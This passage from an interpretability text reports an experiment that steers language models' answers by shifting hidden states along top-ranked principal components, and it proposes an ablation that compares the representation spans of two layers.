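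Even among the leading components, variance is a poor guide to how much a component affects the model's answer. Lee and Vijayan ranked their 30 components by how well the answer's position along each could be predicted from the question and the marker before the answer. They then shifted the last marker's state by the same amount along either the best three or the worst three, at five middle layers. Shifting along the best three changed the model's answer in 70–100% of trials for 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, but in only 9% for the other, Gemma 3 on products and companies. Shifting along the worst three changed it in at most 25%.

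The same approach can test how much the part of a layer's span that another layer lacks matters to the model. For example, one can remove everything along layer 3's directions from layer 9's directions, set each state's components along the remaining directions to their average across states, and measure how much the model's predictions change. The control removes the same amount of variance along directions that the two layers share. If the predictions change much less than in the control, the spans differ mainly in directions that matter little to the model.
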